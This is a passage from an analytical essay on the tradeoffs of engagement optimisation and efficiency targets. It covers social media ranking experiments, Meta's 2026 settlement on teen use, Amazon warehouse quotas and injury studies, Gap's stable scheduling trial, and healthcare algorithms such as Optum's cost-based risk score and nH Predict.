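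Masnick takes this as evidence that the verdicts against Meta and YouTube rest on bad science. But the Los Angeles verdict concerned only Kaley, who could be one of the small number Nesi describes. Masnick has a stronger case that blanket bans may do little for these teenagers while cutting others off from friends and support.

Compulsive use seems to be a better warning sign than hours of use. In a 2025 study in JAMA, Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed more than 4,000 American children from about the age of ten. Those whose compulsive use of social media was high or rising had roughly two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, while total screen time did not predict that risk. The study can't rule out that distress came first and drove the compulsive use.

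Many people who call themselves addicted may just have a strong habit. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that 18% of the American Instagram users they surveyed felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. They also found that people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less able to control it.

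## What it costs to put other values ahead of engagement

If late-night notifications keep some teenagers awake, a platform could stop sending them, but it might then lose visits to a rival that still sends them. Defenders of technology firms say that critics ignore such losses. Platforms have measured some of these losses, and the results depend a lot on what they changed and how long they waited to measure the effects.

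### When a tradeoff is real

A product faces a tradeoff between two goals when no available change would improve one without worsening the other. Until the product reaches that point, the firm can still improve both.

Take posts A and B from the earlier example, whose predicted engagement scores were 0.30 and 0.25. Suppose the firm also predicts each post's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, perhaps from surveys, and gives A 0.2 and B 0.7. It then ranks posts by a combined score:

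score = predicted engagement + w × quality

| Weight on quality (w) | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

B ranks above A once w is above 0.1. Predicted engagement in the top slot then falls by a sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25. That's a lot for a company that celebrates gains of 1%, but the user can still see A one place further down. If people look at the second post half as often as the first, swapping the two cuts the pair's predicted engagement from 0.425 to 0.40, or about 6%.

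Suppose the system had overlooked post C, from an old friend, with an engagement score of 0.31 and a quality score of 0.6. C beats A on both counts, so a firm showing A could switch to C without any tradeoff. Replacing C with B would then gain only 0.1 of quality for a loss of 0.06 of engagement, so the firm would do it only if w were above 0.6. The first improvements in quality may require no loss of engagement even if later ones do, so a firm with a mediocre feed may not face a tradeoff until its feed is much better.

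Somebody still has to choose w, and a pluralist like Berlin would deny that any formula could determine it. The lost engagement harms the firm, but not necessarily users.

### What platforms found when they tried

In 2024 Tom Cunningham and colleagues published a paper on ranking content by signals other than engagement. The paper was based on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cited. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, both worked on the paper and discussed it with Hendrix (2024) in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*.

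Stray acknowledged that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back over the long term, and that people who return for years are probably getting something from the product. But posts that attract a lot of engagement are often low quality, and platforms that give quality more weight tend to keep more of their users.

Some of the evidence for that last claim is only a list of firms' practices. YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. These practices suggest that the firms find such signals useful, but they don't show how much the firms gain from them.

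Facebook has better evidence. In 2019 it ran an experiment called the Minimum Integrity Holdout, which removed the quality signals from the feed, including predictions of clickbait and of how authoritative a source was. According to Stray, people used the platform less without them. Iyer added that the benefit of having the protections took two years to appear and that they cost engagement at first. (The transcript words this the other way round, but no other reading fits the rest of what the two of them said.)

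A delay like that matters because most A/B tests are much shorter. Suppose a change immediately cuts viewing by 1%, but viewing then rises by 0.1 percentage points a month because fewer people leave. Viewing returns to its original level after ten months, and the firm has made up the total loss after twenty. A team that ran a two-week test would see a loss of about 1% and reject the change.

Facebook found the same pattern with notifications. In 2022 its data scientists described an experiment in which some users received only the few notifications most likely to matter to them. These users opened the app less at first, as the team expected, but over the following months their use recovered and eventually rose above that of people who still got every notification. They were also more satisfied. Perhaps people take notifications more seriously when most of them are worth opening. A firm that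 judged the change by its first few weeks would have kept sending alerts that annoyed people and eventually reduced their visits.

Facebook had less success when it tried to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". The New York Times reported in November 2020 that the company had surveyed users about whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict these ratings and pushed the worst posts down the feed. In a test, this reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which demoted more posts but each less strongly. The company approved this version, which left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce use.

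This looks like a real tradeoff, at least in the short run. The stronger version improved the feed but reduced visits, so Facebook picked the strongest version that didn't reduce them. But the quality signals and the notifications also seemed to hurt engagement at first. Nobody outside Facebook, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows whether visits would have recovered if the company had kept the stronger version for two years.

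Firms are also happy to publish findings that treating users well benefits the business. The notifications result appeared on a company blog, while the "bad for the world" test became public because journalists obtained internal documents. The published evidence therefore probably makes improvements that don't reduce engagement look more common than they are.

### Why the usual story is too simple

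Iyer partly agrees with the common view that platforms optimise for engagement because they care only about profit, since engagement is still the main factor in ranking and often conflicts with quality. But many people inside the companies know about the problem and have working solutions. They have to persuade a manager to accept worse numbers now for better ones in two years, when, as Iyer said, "nobody knows what actually will be good in two years".

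On this account, a firm can fail to make a change that would have raised its profits. Critics who say firms will do anything for money then have to explain why firms pass up some of it, and defenders can't assume that a firm's current design is the best one even for its shareholders.

Ignorance is part of the explanation too. Stray says companies keep their experimental results secret from competitors, so a smaller platform that can't afford large experiments may never learn that better posts would keep its users. He and his co-authors wanted to fix this by documenting what the people in the room already believed.

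Some alternatives require few resources. One is to check whether a post appeals to different kinds of people, since an article that both Republicans and Democrats like tends to be better than one that only one side likes. X's Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to posts, uses this principle. A second alternative is a small "x" button on each post that lets users dismiss it. Stray says only 1% or 2% of people use most feed controls, but many more use this one, and their dismissals predict fairly well what they would say in a survey.

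### Ranking by users' values or a publisher's

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tried replacing engagement altogether as the basis for ranking posts, using the same scale of 19 values as the study of 715 X users. A language model labels the values each post expresses, the user sets a weight for each value, and the system ranks posts by the weighted total. For example, a user could turn up caring and turn down achievement.

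Two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, tested this on participants' own X feeds. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, people set the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new feed beside the ordinary one, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, but it became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

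The new feeds ranked posts in an order almost unrelated to the old one. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the new and old orders was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. At 0.06, the two feeds agree on which of two randomly chosen posts comes first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

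The recognition test measures whether people can recognise a feed, not whether they prefer it or how much engagement a platform would lose. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which demoting hostile political posts had no measurable effect on engagement. But that experiment moved only about a tenth of posts, so it is weak evidence of how reordering everything would affect engagement.

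A publisher may want to promote values that its readers didn't choose. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, developed a method for this and tested it on data from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet. It multiplies each article's predicted chance of a click by a ratio:

share of the category that the publisher wants ÷ share that the system now gives it

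Suppose crime stories get 30% of recommendations and the editors want 20%, while opinion pieces get 2% and the editors want 4%. The system multiplies the predicted chance of a click by two-thirds for every crime story and by two for every opinion piece. If a reader has a 9% chance of clicking on a murder story and a 5% chance of clicking on an opinion piece, the adjusted figures are 6% and 10%, so the opinion piece moves ahead. A devoted reader of crime stories would still get plenty of them, because the system starts from its predictions for each reader. The publisher can also apply only part of the correction.

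The researchers then used more than 13 million records of what readers saw and clicked to test how often each ranking put articles they had clicked above ones they had ignored. Pursuing the publisher's values made the rankings more accurate when the target was the mix of categories that editors had chosen, but generally less accurate when it was an equal share for every category.

The editors' mix may have done well because editors already know what their readers like. The test also used past clicks, so it can't show how people would respond to the new rankings over several months. Kruse and colleagues say live trials should come next.

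### Acting alone

All these experiments concern a firm's own users. A firm may also hesitate to put other values ahead of engagement because its users can go elsewhere, so it would change only if its competitors did, just as a student would leave TikTok only if other students did. Meta made this argument when it settled with the states in August 2026.

Reports of the settlement's total differ. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, added up the payments listed in the settlement's exhibits and got $11.66 billion guaranteed over ten years, plus $5.02 billion that depends on Meta's rivals. Legal costs and an older privacy case bring the minimum to $12.19 billion and the maximum to $17.21 billion. *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives similar figures of $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. Meta (2026) gave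 a total of about $18 billion, probably because it included Texas's separate $1 billion deal. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

The guaranteed payments come to about $1.17 billion a year. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, so each year's payment equals less than two days of that revenue. The restrictions on teenagers could matter more.

| Default for users under 18 | Meta alone | If TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept similar rules |
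|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Length of these commitments | 5 years | 10 years |

Only a parent can loosen the limits. Messaging doesn't count towards the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, mute most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide like counts. It has until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and until 2027 for many of the other changes.

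To see how much difference this could make, Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues applied the rules to records of American teenagers' phone use. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports the results, which appeared in JAMA in November.

| Effect of the rules | Applied to Meta's two apps | Applied to five large platforms |
|---|---|---|
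| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on heavy days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of these teenagers' time on the five platforms, which is why so few would reach the limit. Hale called the estimates "an outer limit". They count the minutes that the rules would have blocked, but a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok. Meta would then lose ten minutes of viewing and the teenager would gain no sleep. A firm that restricts use on its own can therefore lose all the viewing time it blocks while its users get hardly any of the benefit.

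### Paying states to regulate your rivals

The settlement tries to solve this problem with a conditional payment. Meta pays the states an extra $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept similar time limits and age checks, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also owe the states at least as much as Meta's extra payment. The technology newsletter Platformer compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best by holding out while the others restrain themselves. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes that Meta would lose less by having gone first if Google and TikTok made the same changes.

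The solution is ingenious but uncomfortable. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the payment a "bounty" and could find no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. A month later TikTok made a similar arrangement with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Keller considers TikTok's promised changes weak compared with Meta's. If other states accept TikTok's terms, the industry may end up with a lower common standard than the one Meta proposed.

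Meta also kept most of its methods for holding attention during the hours it is still allowed. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, but Stray's figures suggest that few will. The Knight-Georgetown Institute objects in *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* that important features for maximising engagement stay on by default. Jennifer King of Stanford University says in Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that the agreement doesn't deal with infinite scroll at all.

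Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, made a similar complaint in ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026). He said two hours a day of alcohol or cigarettes would still be bad for you because of what they deliver. The comparison holds only if the feed is harmful in any amount, which the evidence on average users doesn't support. But he is right that a time limit doesn't improve what people see during those two hours.

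A chronological feed might not improve them either. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University argued that users dislike such feeds and that Meta should have let them choose the topics and people they want to see. In the 2020 election experiment, people with chronological feeds saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Under the settlement, the choice is between Meta's algorithm and none, but many of the improvements that reduce engagement less come from a better algorithm.

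### Rules in Europe and California

European regulators are targeting the features that the American settlement leaves alone. In its preliminary findings on TikTok, the European Commission suggested that the company might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendation system. In its July findings on Instagram and Facebook, it named infinite scroll again, as well as autoplay and push notifications. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But preliminary findings are accusations, and the companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

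These rules would apply to every large platform in the EU, so a firm that complied wouldn't have to fear that its rivals would carry on as before. The EU can therefore require more expensive changes than a company would make voluntarily, but a mistake in the rules could be expensive for every large platform at once.

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving children feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and restricts notifications at night and during school hours. Under the Meta settlement, teenagers get the personalised feed unless they or a parent opt out. Since so few people change their settings, this difference in defaults could matter more than anything else in the law or the settlement.

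NetChoice, a trade group for technology firms, challenged SB 976 in court. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block most of the law, including the rule on feeds. It did block a requirement to hide like counts by default, because California had less restrictive ways to protect children's mental health. As passed, the law also requires platforms to check users' ages from January 2027. Until then, the rules cover only users the platform knows are children.

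### Free speech

Meta has agreed in a settlement to hide like counts from teenagers in 47 states, although a court had stopped California from requiring this. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, regards the settlement as a way round the Constitution by "jawboning", which means pressing a company to restrict speech that the government couldn't restrict itself.

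Supporters reply that Meta agreed to the terms, and the settlement says that everyone signed it freely. Kosseff points out that Meta's consent counts for less because it had warned of liability of up to $1.4 trillion, and that Meta can't waive its users' rights anyway. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that it isn't clear whether users have any legal way to challenge the agreement.

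The settlement's midnight cut-off applies to a post whatever its subject, whether dance or contraception, but the duty to keep "age inappropriate" material away from teenagers depends on content. State attorneys general can now sue if they think Meta has failed in that duty. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that they will use this power against posts about sexuality and reproductive health (EFF (2026)). Meta has already removed information about abortion medication under its rule on restricted goods, which the settlement makes enforceable. The states could have obtained the time limits without the rules on content, so protecting teenagers' sleep didn't require putting such posts at risk.

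### Age checks and privacy

The time limits are harder to separate from age checks, because Meta can't apply the limits to teenagers unless it knows which users are teenagers. Within a year it must assess the age of every user in the participating states. An adult who opens a new account and hasn't completed the age check after 14 days gets a teen account.

The settlement limits how many teenagers the checks may mistake for adults. For methods that Meta buys from other companies, the limits after a year are 3% of those aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. EFF notes that there is no limit on mistakes in the other direction. This gives Meta a reason to treat doubtful cases as teenagers. If it had 100 million adult users in these states and misjudged 2% of them, two million adults would have to appeal or accept a bedtime. (Both numbers are made up.)

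Meta must delete most of the data it collects for the checks, use encryption and offer an appeal. EFF replies that the deadline for deletion is only a "reasonable period of time", and that Meta must also keep monitoring adults' accounts for signs that they belong to teenagers. Béjar, usually one of Meta's harsher critics, thinks the section on age checks is fairly good because it sets targets and requires independent tests. Both could be right, because safety and privacy conflict here, at least until someone invents a check that reveals only a person's age group.

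EFF also objects to giving parents control of the limits. To loosen them, a teenager has to let a parent supervise the account, which shows the parent the names of everyone the teenager is connected to or exchanges messages with. This may be fine for most families, but a gay teenager whose parents would throw them out has to either accept the limit of two hours a day or risk their parents finding out from those names.

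EFF says time limits, overnight blocks and pauses would be useful at any age if people could set them for themselves. The experiment in which most adults kept limits on their own phone use suggests that many would use them. Offering these controls to everyone would require no age check. But Meta told ABC News that adults will get only versions of individual controls, such as daily time reminders, and won't be able to opt into the full set of protections that teenagers have.

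## Whether efficiency targets displace safety and care

People subject to efficiency targets often have less power to protect themselves than the users of a social media feed. An adult who regrets an evening on Instagram can delete the app, but a warehouse worker who finds the pace too fast can't slow down without risking the job, and a patient can't easily change insurers in the middle of a hospital stay. Efficiency also has clearer benefits than extra viewing time, though, because it can make goods cheaper and free a bed for the next patient.

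### How Amazon tracks its warehouse workers

Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in over 1,000 American warehouses. Much of what outsiders know about their pace of work comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The staff interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The documents are the stronger evidence, because the workers had volunteered and so weren't a random sample.

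In the warehouses that use robots, a robot brings a tall set of shelves to a worker, who takes out an item, scans it and puts it in a bin. Timing the scans lets the company calculate several measures:

- **Rate** is the number of items a worker handles per hour. Workers described targets of up to 350 for putting items on shelves, 450 for picking them off and 600 for sealing small packages.
- **Takt time** is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it to 13 seconds or less, and time spent stretching, going to the toilet or dealing with a jammed machine all counted.
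- **Unknown idle time** is time when a worker is logged on but inactive, or logged off for at least 30 minutes in total without a valid reason. More than an hour of it in a shift counts as "time off task".

Amazon also ranks people who do the same job and automatically sends disciplinary write-ups to the slowest 5%. Amazon says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving, so it asks people only for what the vast majority can do. This should prevent impossible targets, but if 100 packers all speed up by 10%, the expected rate rises too, and five of them are still the slowest 5%. In October 2020, as a safeguard, Amazon sent write-ups only to people working at less than half the expected rate. The Senate staff couldn't establish whether it still does.

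### What Amazon's own researchers found

None of these measures records whether a worker is in pain. In 2020 an Amazon team called Project Soteria studied which of 42 factors were causing injuries. That March, because of the pandemic, Amazon had paused its automatic write-ups for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. The team concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. It also found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, although some of these workers may have been slow because they were already in pain.

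According to the Senate HELP Committee, the team asked to keep both policies, but senior leaders refused. The leaders wanted proposals that would prevent injuries without slowing work or delaying deliveries. The team then began looking for the highest rates that would keep injuries below a chosen level. When Amazon brought write-ups back that October, it limited them to the slowest 3%, but it later returned to 5%.

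In 2021 the team tried having pickers at a Washington State warehouse spend at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal injuries, such as strained backs and shoulders, fell by half. The picking rate dropped at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it had risen above its starting level. Facebook saw the same pattern of an early drop and later recovery when it sent fewer notifications. The warehouse trial lasted only three months at one site, so it can't prove much, but the result was promising enough to justify a larger trial. Amazon considered one at eight more sites, and has said publicly that it uses some job rotation. The Senate staff found no evidence that it made this scheme permanent.

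Another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, studied how many items a picker could handle before straining the lower back too much. It recommended a limit of 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks. The average picker was handling 2,398. The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal injury by 19.1%. The number of picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk is proportional to picks. Elsewhere it estimated that each extra 100 items raised the risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. By that estimate, the limit would reduce the risk by only 3% or 4%.

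The Elderwand team wanted software to enforce the limit on picking by making fast pickers take breaks. Amazon says a pilot showed that this didn't work. But its lawyers cited testimony that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, and the pilot was too small to detect a change in injuries. The pilot therefore didn't test whether picking fewer items protects people's backs, and Amazon could still have lowered the rate at which it expected workers to pick.

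In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds between robots. Amazon asked a group of its economists, engineers and scientists to check the team's analysis. The reviewers found no significant causal link between speed and injuries. In their data, people who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of people who averaged 100. The reviewers thought this difference might reflect the slower workers' "frailty".

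The reviewers reasonably worried that the Soteria team had overlooked other causes of injury, but their own comparison had a similar problem. They couldn't follow anyone from one day to the next, so a picker who slowed down because of a bad back and reported it that afternoon would count as a slow worker who got hurt. They acknowledged this, and that they had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach. Then they recommended against a pilot of the slower robots, and Amazon dropped it. A well-designed pilot could have provided better evidence than either analysis.

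### Amazon's reply and the rulings

Amazon calls the Soteria analysis unsound and says it never used it. It also argues that if speed caused injuries, they should have risen as deliveries got faster. Instead, from 2019 to 2023 its US rate of recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid, fell by 28%, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day fell by 75%. But Amazon also says it sped up deliveries by moving products closer to customers and cutting steps out of the process, rather than by pushing people harder. If so, the trend is little evidence of how injury risk changes when a picker handles 350 items an hour instead of 216.

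A falling injury rate can still be high. Senate staff calculated that the injury rate at Amazon's warehouses was nearly twice that of other American warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023. Amazon compares itself only with warehouses that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own buildings in that comparison average 1,400. Very large warehouses may be more dangerous for reasons other than pace, so a fair comparison would match each Amazon building with others of a similar size.

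Amazon won the main legal test of these claims. Washington State's labour regulator had cited it four times over repetitive movements and a fast pace of work at three warehouses. In July 2024 Judge Stephen Pfeifer threw out all four citations. By Amazon's account in Claims Journal (2024), he found too little evidence that the pace was hazardous. He also found the regulator "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). An appeals board upheld the ruling that October, and the regulator said it would take the case to the superior court.

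Judge Pfeifer heard weeks of testimony from both sides, including criticism of the Soteria analysis, so his ruling deserves a lot of weight. It means the regulator failed to prove its case about particular jobs, not that the pace is safe. It also doesn't change the fact that Amazon's leaders rejected the Soteria team's proposals in 2020. The reason on record was productivity, and nobody at Amazon reviewed the team's methods until two years later.

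The US Department of Labor settled with Amazon in December 2024, shortly before ten cases were due to go to trial. Amazon agreed to assess the physical risks of its jobs nationwide, test ways to reduce them and pay a penalty of $145,000. It made that much profit about every two minutes in 2023, so its obligations under the agreement, which last two years, matter more than the penalty. Amazon said the agreement included no claim of wrongdoing over the withdrawn citations and didn't require any new safety controls.

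### Quota laws

By the end of 2024, the Senate HELP Committee counted four states that required warehouse employers to tell workers about their quotas and the penalties for missing them. New York's law also lets workers take meal and toilet breaks even if they miss a quota as a result, according to Newsday. In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas.

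Such laws give workers something to challenge, which Ben Recht thought mattered more than a better metric. However, their effect depends on what counts as a quota. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas, and a target that changes with the team's performance is hard to write down in advance.

A second New York law avoids this difficulty by dealing with injuries directly. It requires large warehouse employers to set up an injury reduction programme and have a qualified ergonomist, a specialist in fitting jobs to people's bodies, evaluate the risks, according to ADP's *New York Adds Protections for Warehouse Workers* (2025). Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse in New York City say the company has sidestepped the quota law and ignored the newer one, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which funds the union's campaign. The state's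 labour department opened an investigation there in early November 2026 and has yet to decide whether the workers are right.

### Shifts that follow predicted demand

Many retailers use scheduling software to match staff to customers. The software predicts how busy a shop will be each hour from data such as past sales, the season and the weather. Suppose it predicts 60 customers between noon and one and 20 between two and three, and one assistant can serve 20 an hour. It will schedule three assistants for the first hour and one for the second. If the shop is quieter than predicted, the manager may send somebody home.

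When a shop cuts an assistant's shift, the wages saved appear in that week's accounts, but the money the assistant had already paid a babysitter does not. The accounts also leave out the sale the firm loses when a customer walks out because nobody was free to find the right size. Operations researchers have found for over a decade that retailers have too few staff at peak hours and could raise both sales and profits by adding some, according to MR Magazine's *Research*.

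*The Stable Scheduling Study* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) tested a more stable way of scheduling staff at 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap in San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen of the stores, chosen at random, adopted a package of changes from November 2015 to August 2016. Shifts had fixed start and end times, and staff worked the same shifts from week to week where possible. Some part-timers could count on a minimum number of hours, and everyone could swap shifts through an app. The package also included extra staff at selected busy times.

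The peer-reviewed analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), estimated that sales rose by 3.3% while hours of labour fell by 1.8%. At those rates, a store that sold $10,000 of clothes with 100 hours of work would now sell $10,330 with 98.2 hours, raising sales per hour from $100 to about $105. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the savings in labour to greater effort and less lateness. The researchers later reported that staff also slept better.

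Because Gap introduced the changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The extra staff at busy times might have raised sales even if shifts had stayed erratic. All 28 stores had stopped putting staff on call and begun posting schedules two weeks ahead, so the experiment didn't test those reforms. Soon's *What Happened When a Retailer Randomized Stable Scheduling?* (2026), from a company that sells scheduling software, rightly cautions that the result is narrower than the headline suggests.

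Even so, this is good evidence that a firm can lose money by pursuing a narrow efficiency target. Gap's software adjusted staffing to demand, but the researchers found that head office caused much of the instability through late changes to deliveries and promotions. When the first results came out, HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that the stores in the trial had brought in nearly $3 million of extra revenue, but that Gap hadn't committed to stable scheduling. Ravi Iyer described managers at social media companies who won't accept worse numbers now for better ones later. A store manager whose target is this week's wage bill has a similar reason to leave scheduling as it is.

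### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so some systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. One widely used algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care the following year. This left out any illness that nobody had paid to treat, though cost seemed a reasonable proxy for illness because sick people tend to cost more and insurers keep detailed payment records.

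Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, misses appointments and costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly and ranks patients by cost will give the first patient priority for a nurse's help, although the second may need it more.

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average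 and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to be considered. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked only how well it met its target would have found nothing wrong.

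Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new versions of the algorithm on the same data. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a fix. A score combining predictions of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

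Nothing in the study suggests that the manufacturer had known about the bias. Optum, identified in news reports as the manufacturer, replied that its model predicted cost very well, as it was designed to do, and that doctors should use it alongside other information. But many hospitals used the prediction to decide who needed help, and Optum sold it to them for that purpose.

The new target is also imperfect, because a patient who never sees a doctor won't have a diagnosis to count. The researchers measured who got priority for extra help, but not whether missing out made anyone sicker, and such help doesn't always work. A randomised trial of a well-known programme in Camden, New Jersey, published in 2020, found that it didn't reduce hospital readmissions. Still, changing one line of the specification easily fixed most of a serious unfairness.

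### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, so every day a member spends in a nursing home costs the insurer money. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's tool nH Predict compares a patient with records of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital.

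An estimate like this could help a family plan. But in 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth's managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. If the tool predicts 17 days, 1% is about four hours. Recovery times for a broken hip vary by much more than that, so a case manager can only hit the target by treating the prediction as a discharge date. Each stay that ends on schedule then makes the tool look more accurate. The length of the stay also doesn't show whether the patient could climb the stairs at home.

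Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it used a tool called nH Predict to override doctors and end payment for care that people still needed. UnitedHealth answered that the tool guides families and carers but doesn't make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. A similar lawsuit followed against Humana, another insurer that had used the tool.

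The complaint's most quoted figure is a 90% error rate for nH Predict, based on patients winning more than 90% of their appeals. But according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If the insurer refused to pay for 10,000 patients, 20 would appeal and 18 would win, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. Figures for all Medicare Advantage plans are less extreme but still worrying. The health research organisation KFF found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance, and insurers at least partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that were appealed.

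In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue because the plan documents had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The two sides then began exchanging evidence and disputed how much UnitedHealth must disclose about the nH Predict tool. A judge ruling this early in a case assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling didn't settle whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether staff let it make decisions for them.

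A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealth refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase overlapped with the company's purchase of naviHealth, but the figures don't show which refusals were wrong or what part naviHealth's nH Predict algorithm played. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances, so a prediction from other people's records isn't enough on its own.

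Some long stays are unnecessary. From 2016, Medicare made hospitals in certain cities responsible for the full cost of hip and knee replacements, including recovery. Michael Barnett and colleagues found in 2019 that spending per operation fell by about 3%, mainly because fewer patients went to nursing homes or rehabilitation centres, and complications didn't increase. Unlike the managers in STAT's report, Medicare also adjusted payments for quality, which gave hospitals a reason not to send people home too early.

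### How large are the benefits?

Economists led by Paul Dolfen and Liran Einav estimated from card payments that online shopping was worth about 1% of consumption to Americans in 2017, or more than $1,000 per household, mostly because people could buy from a much wider range of sellers. Amazon is responsible for a large part of this gain. The Health Foundation estimated in 2024 that opening a surgical hub in England, which groups routine operations such as hip replacements in one place, raised the number of these operations by about a fifth, a large benefit to patients waiting in pain.

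However, the total benefit of a service doesn't measure the value of its last increase in speed. Suppose a picker costs Amazon $30 an hour, including benefits. At the average pace in the Elderwand study, 266 items an hour, picking costs 11.3 cents an item. At the proposed limit of 216, it would cost 13.9 cents, or 2.6 cents more. This leaves out the cost of new workstations and of any limits that packers and shelf-stackers might need. But even if the full increase were five times as large, the shopper would pay about 13 cents more for a product and keep nearly all the benefits of buying online.

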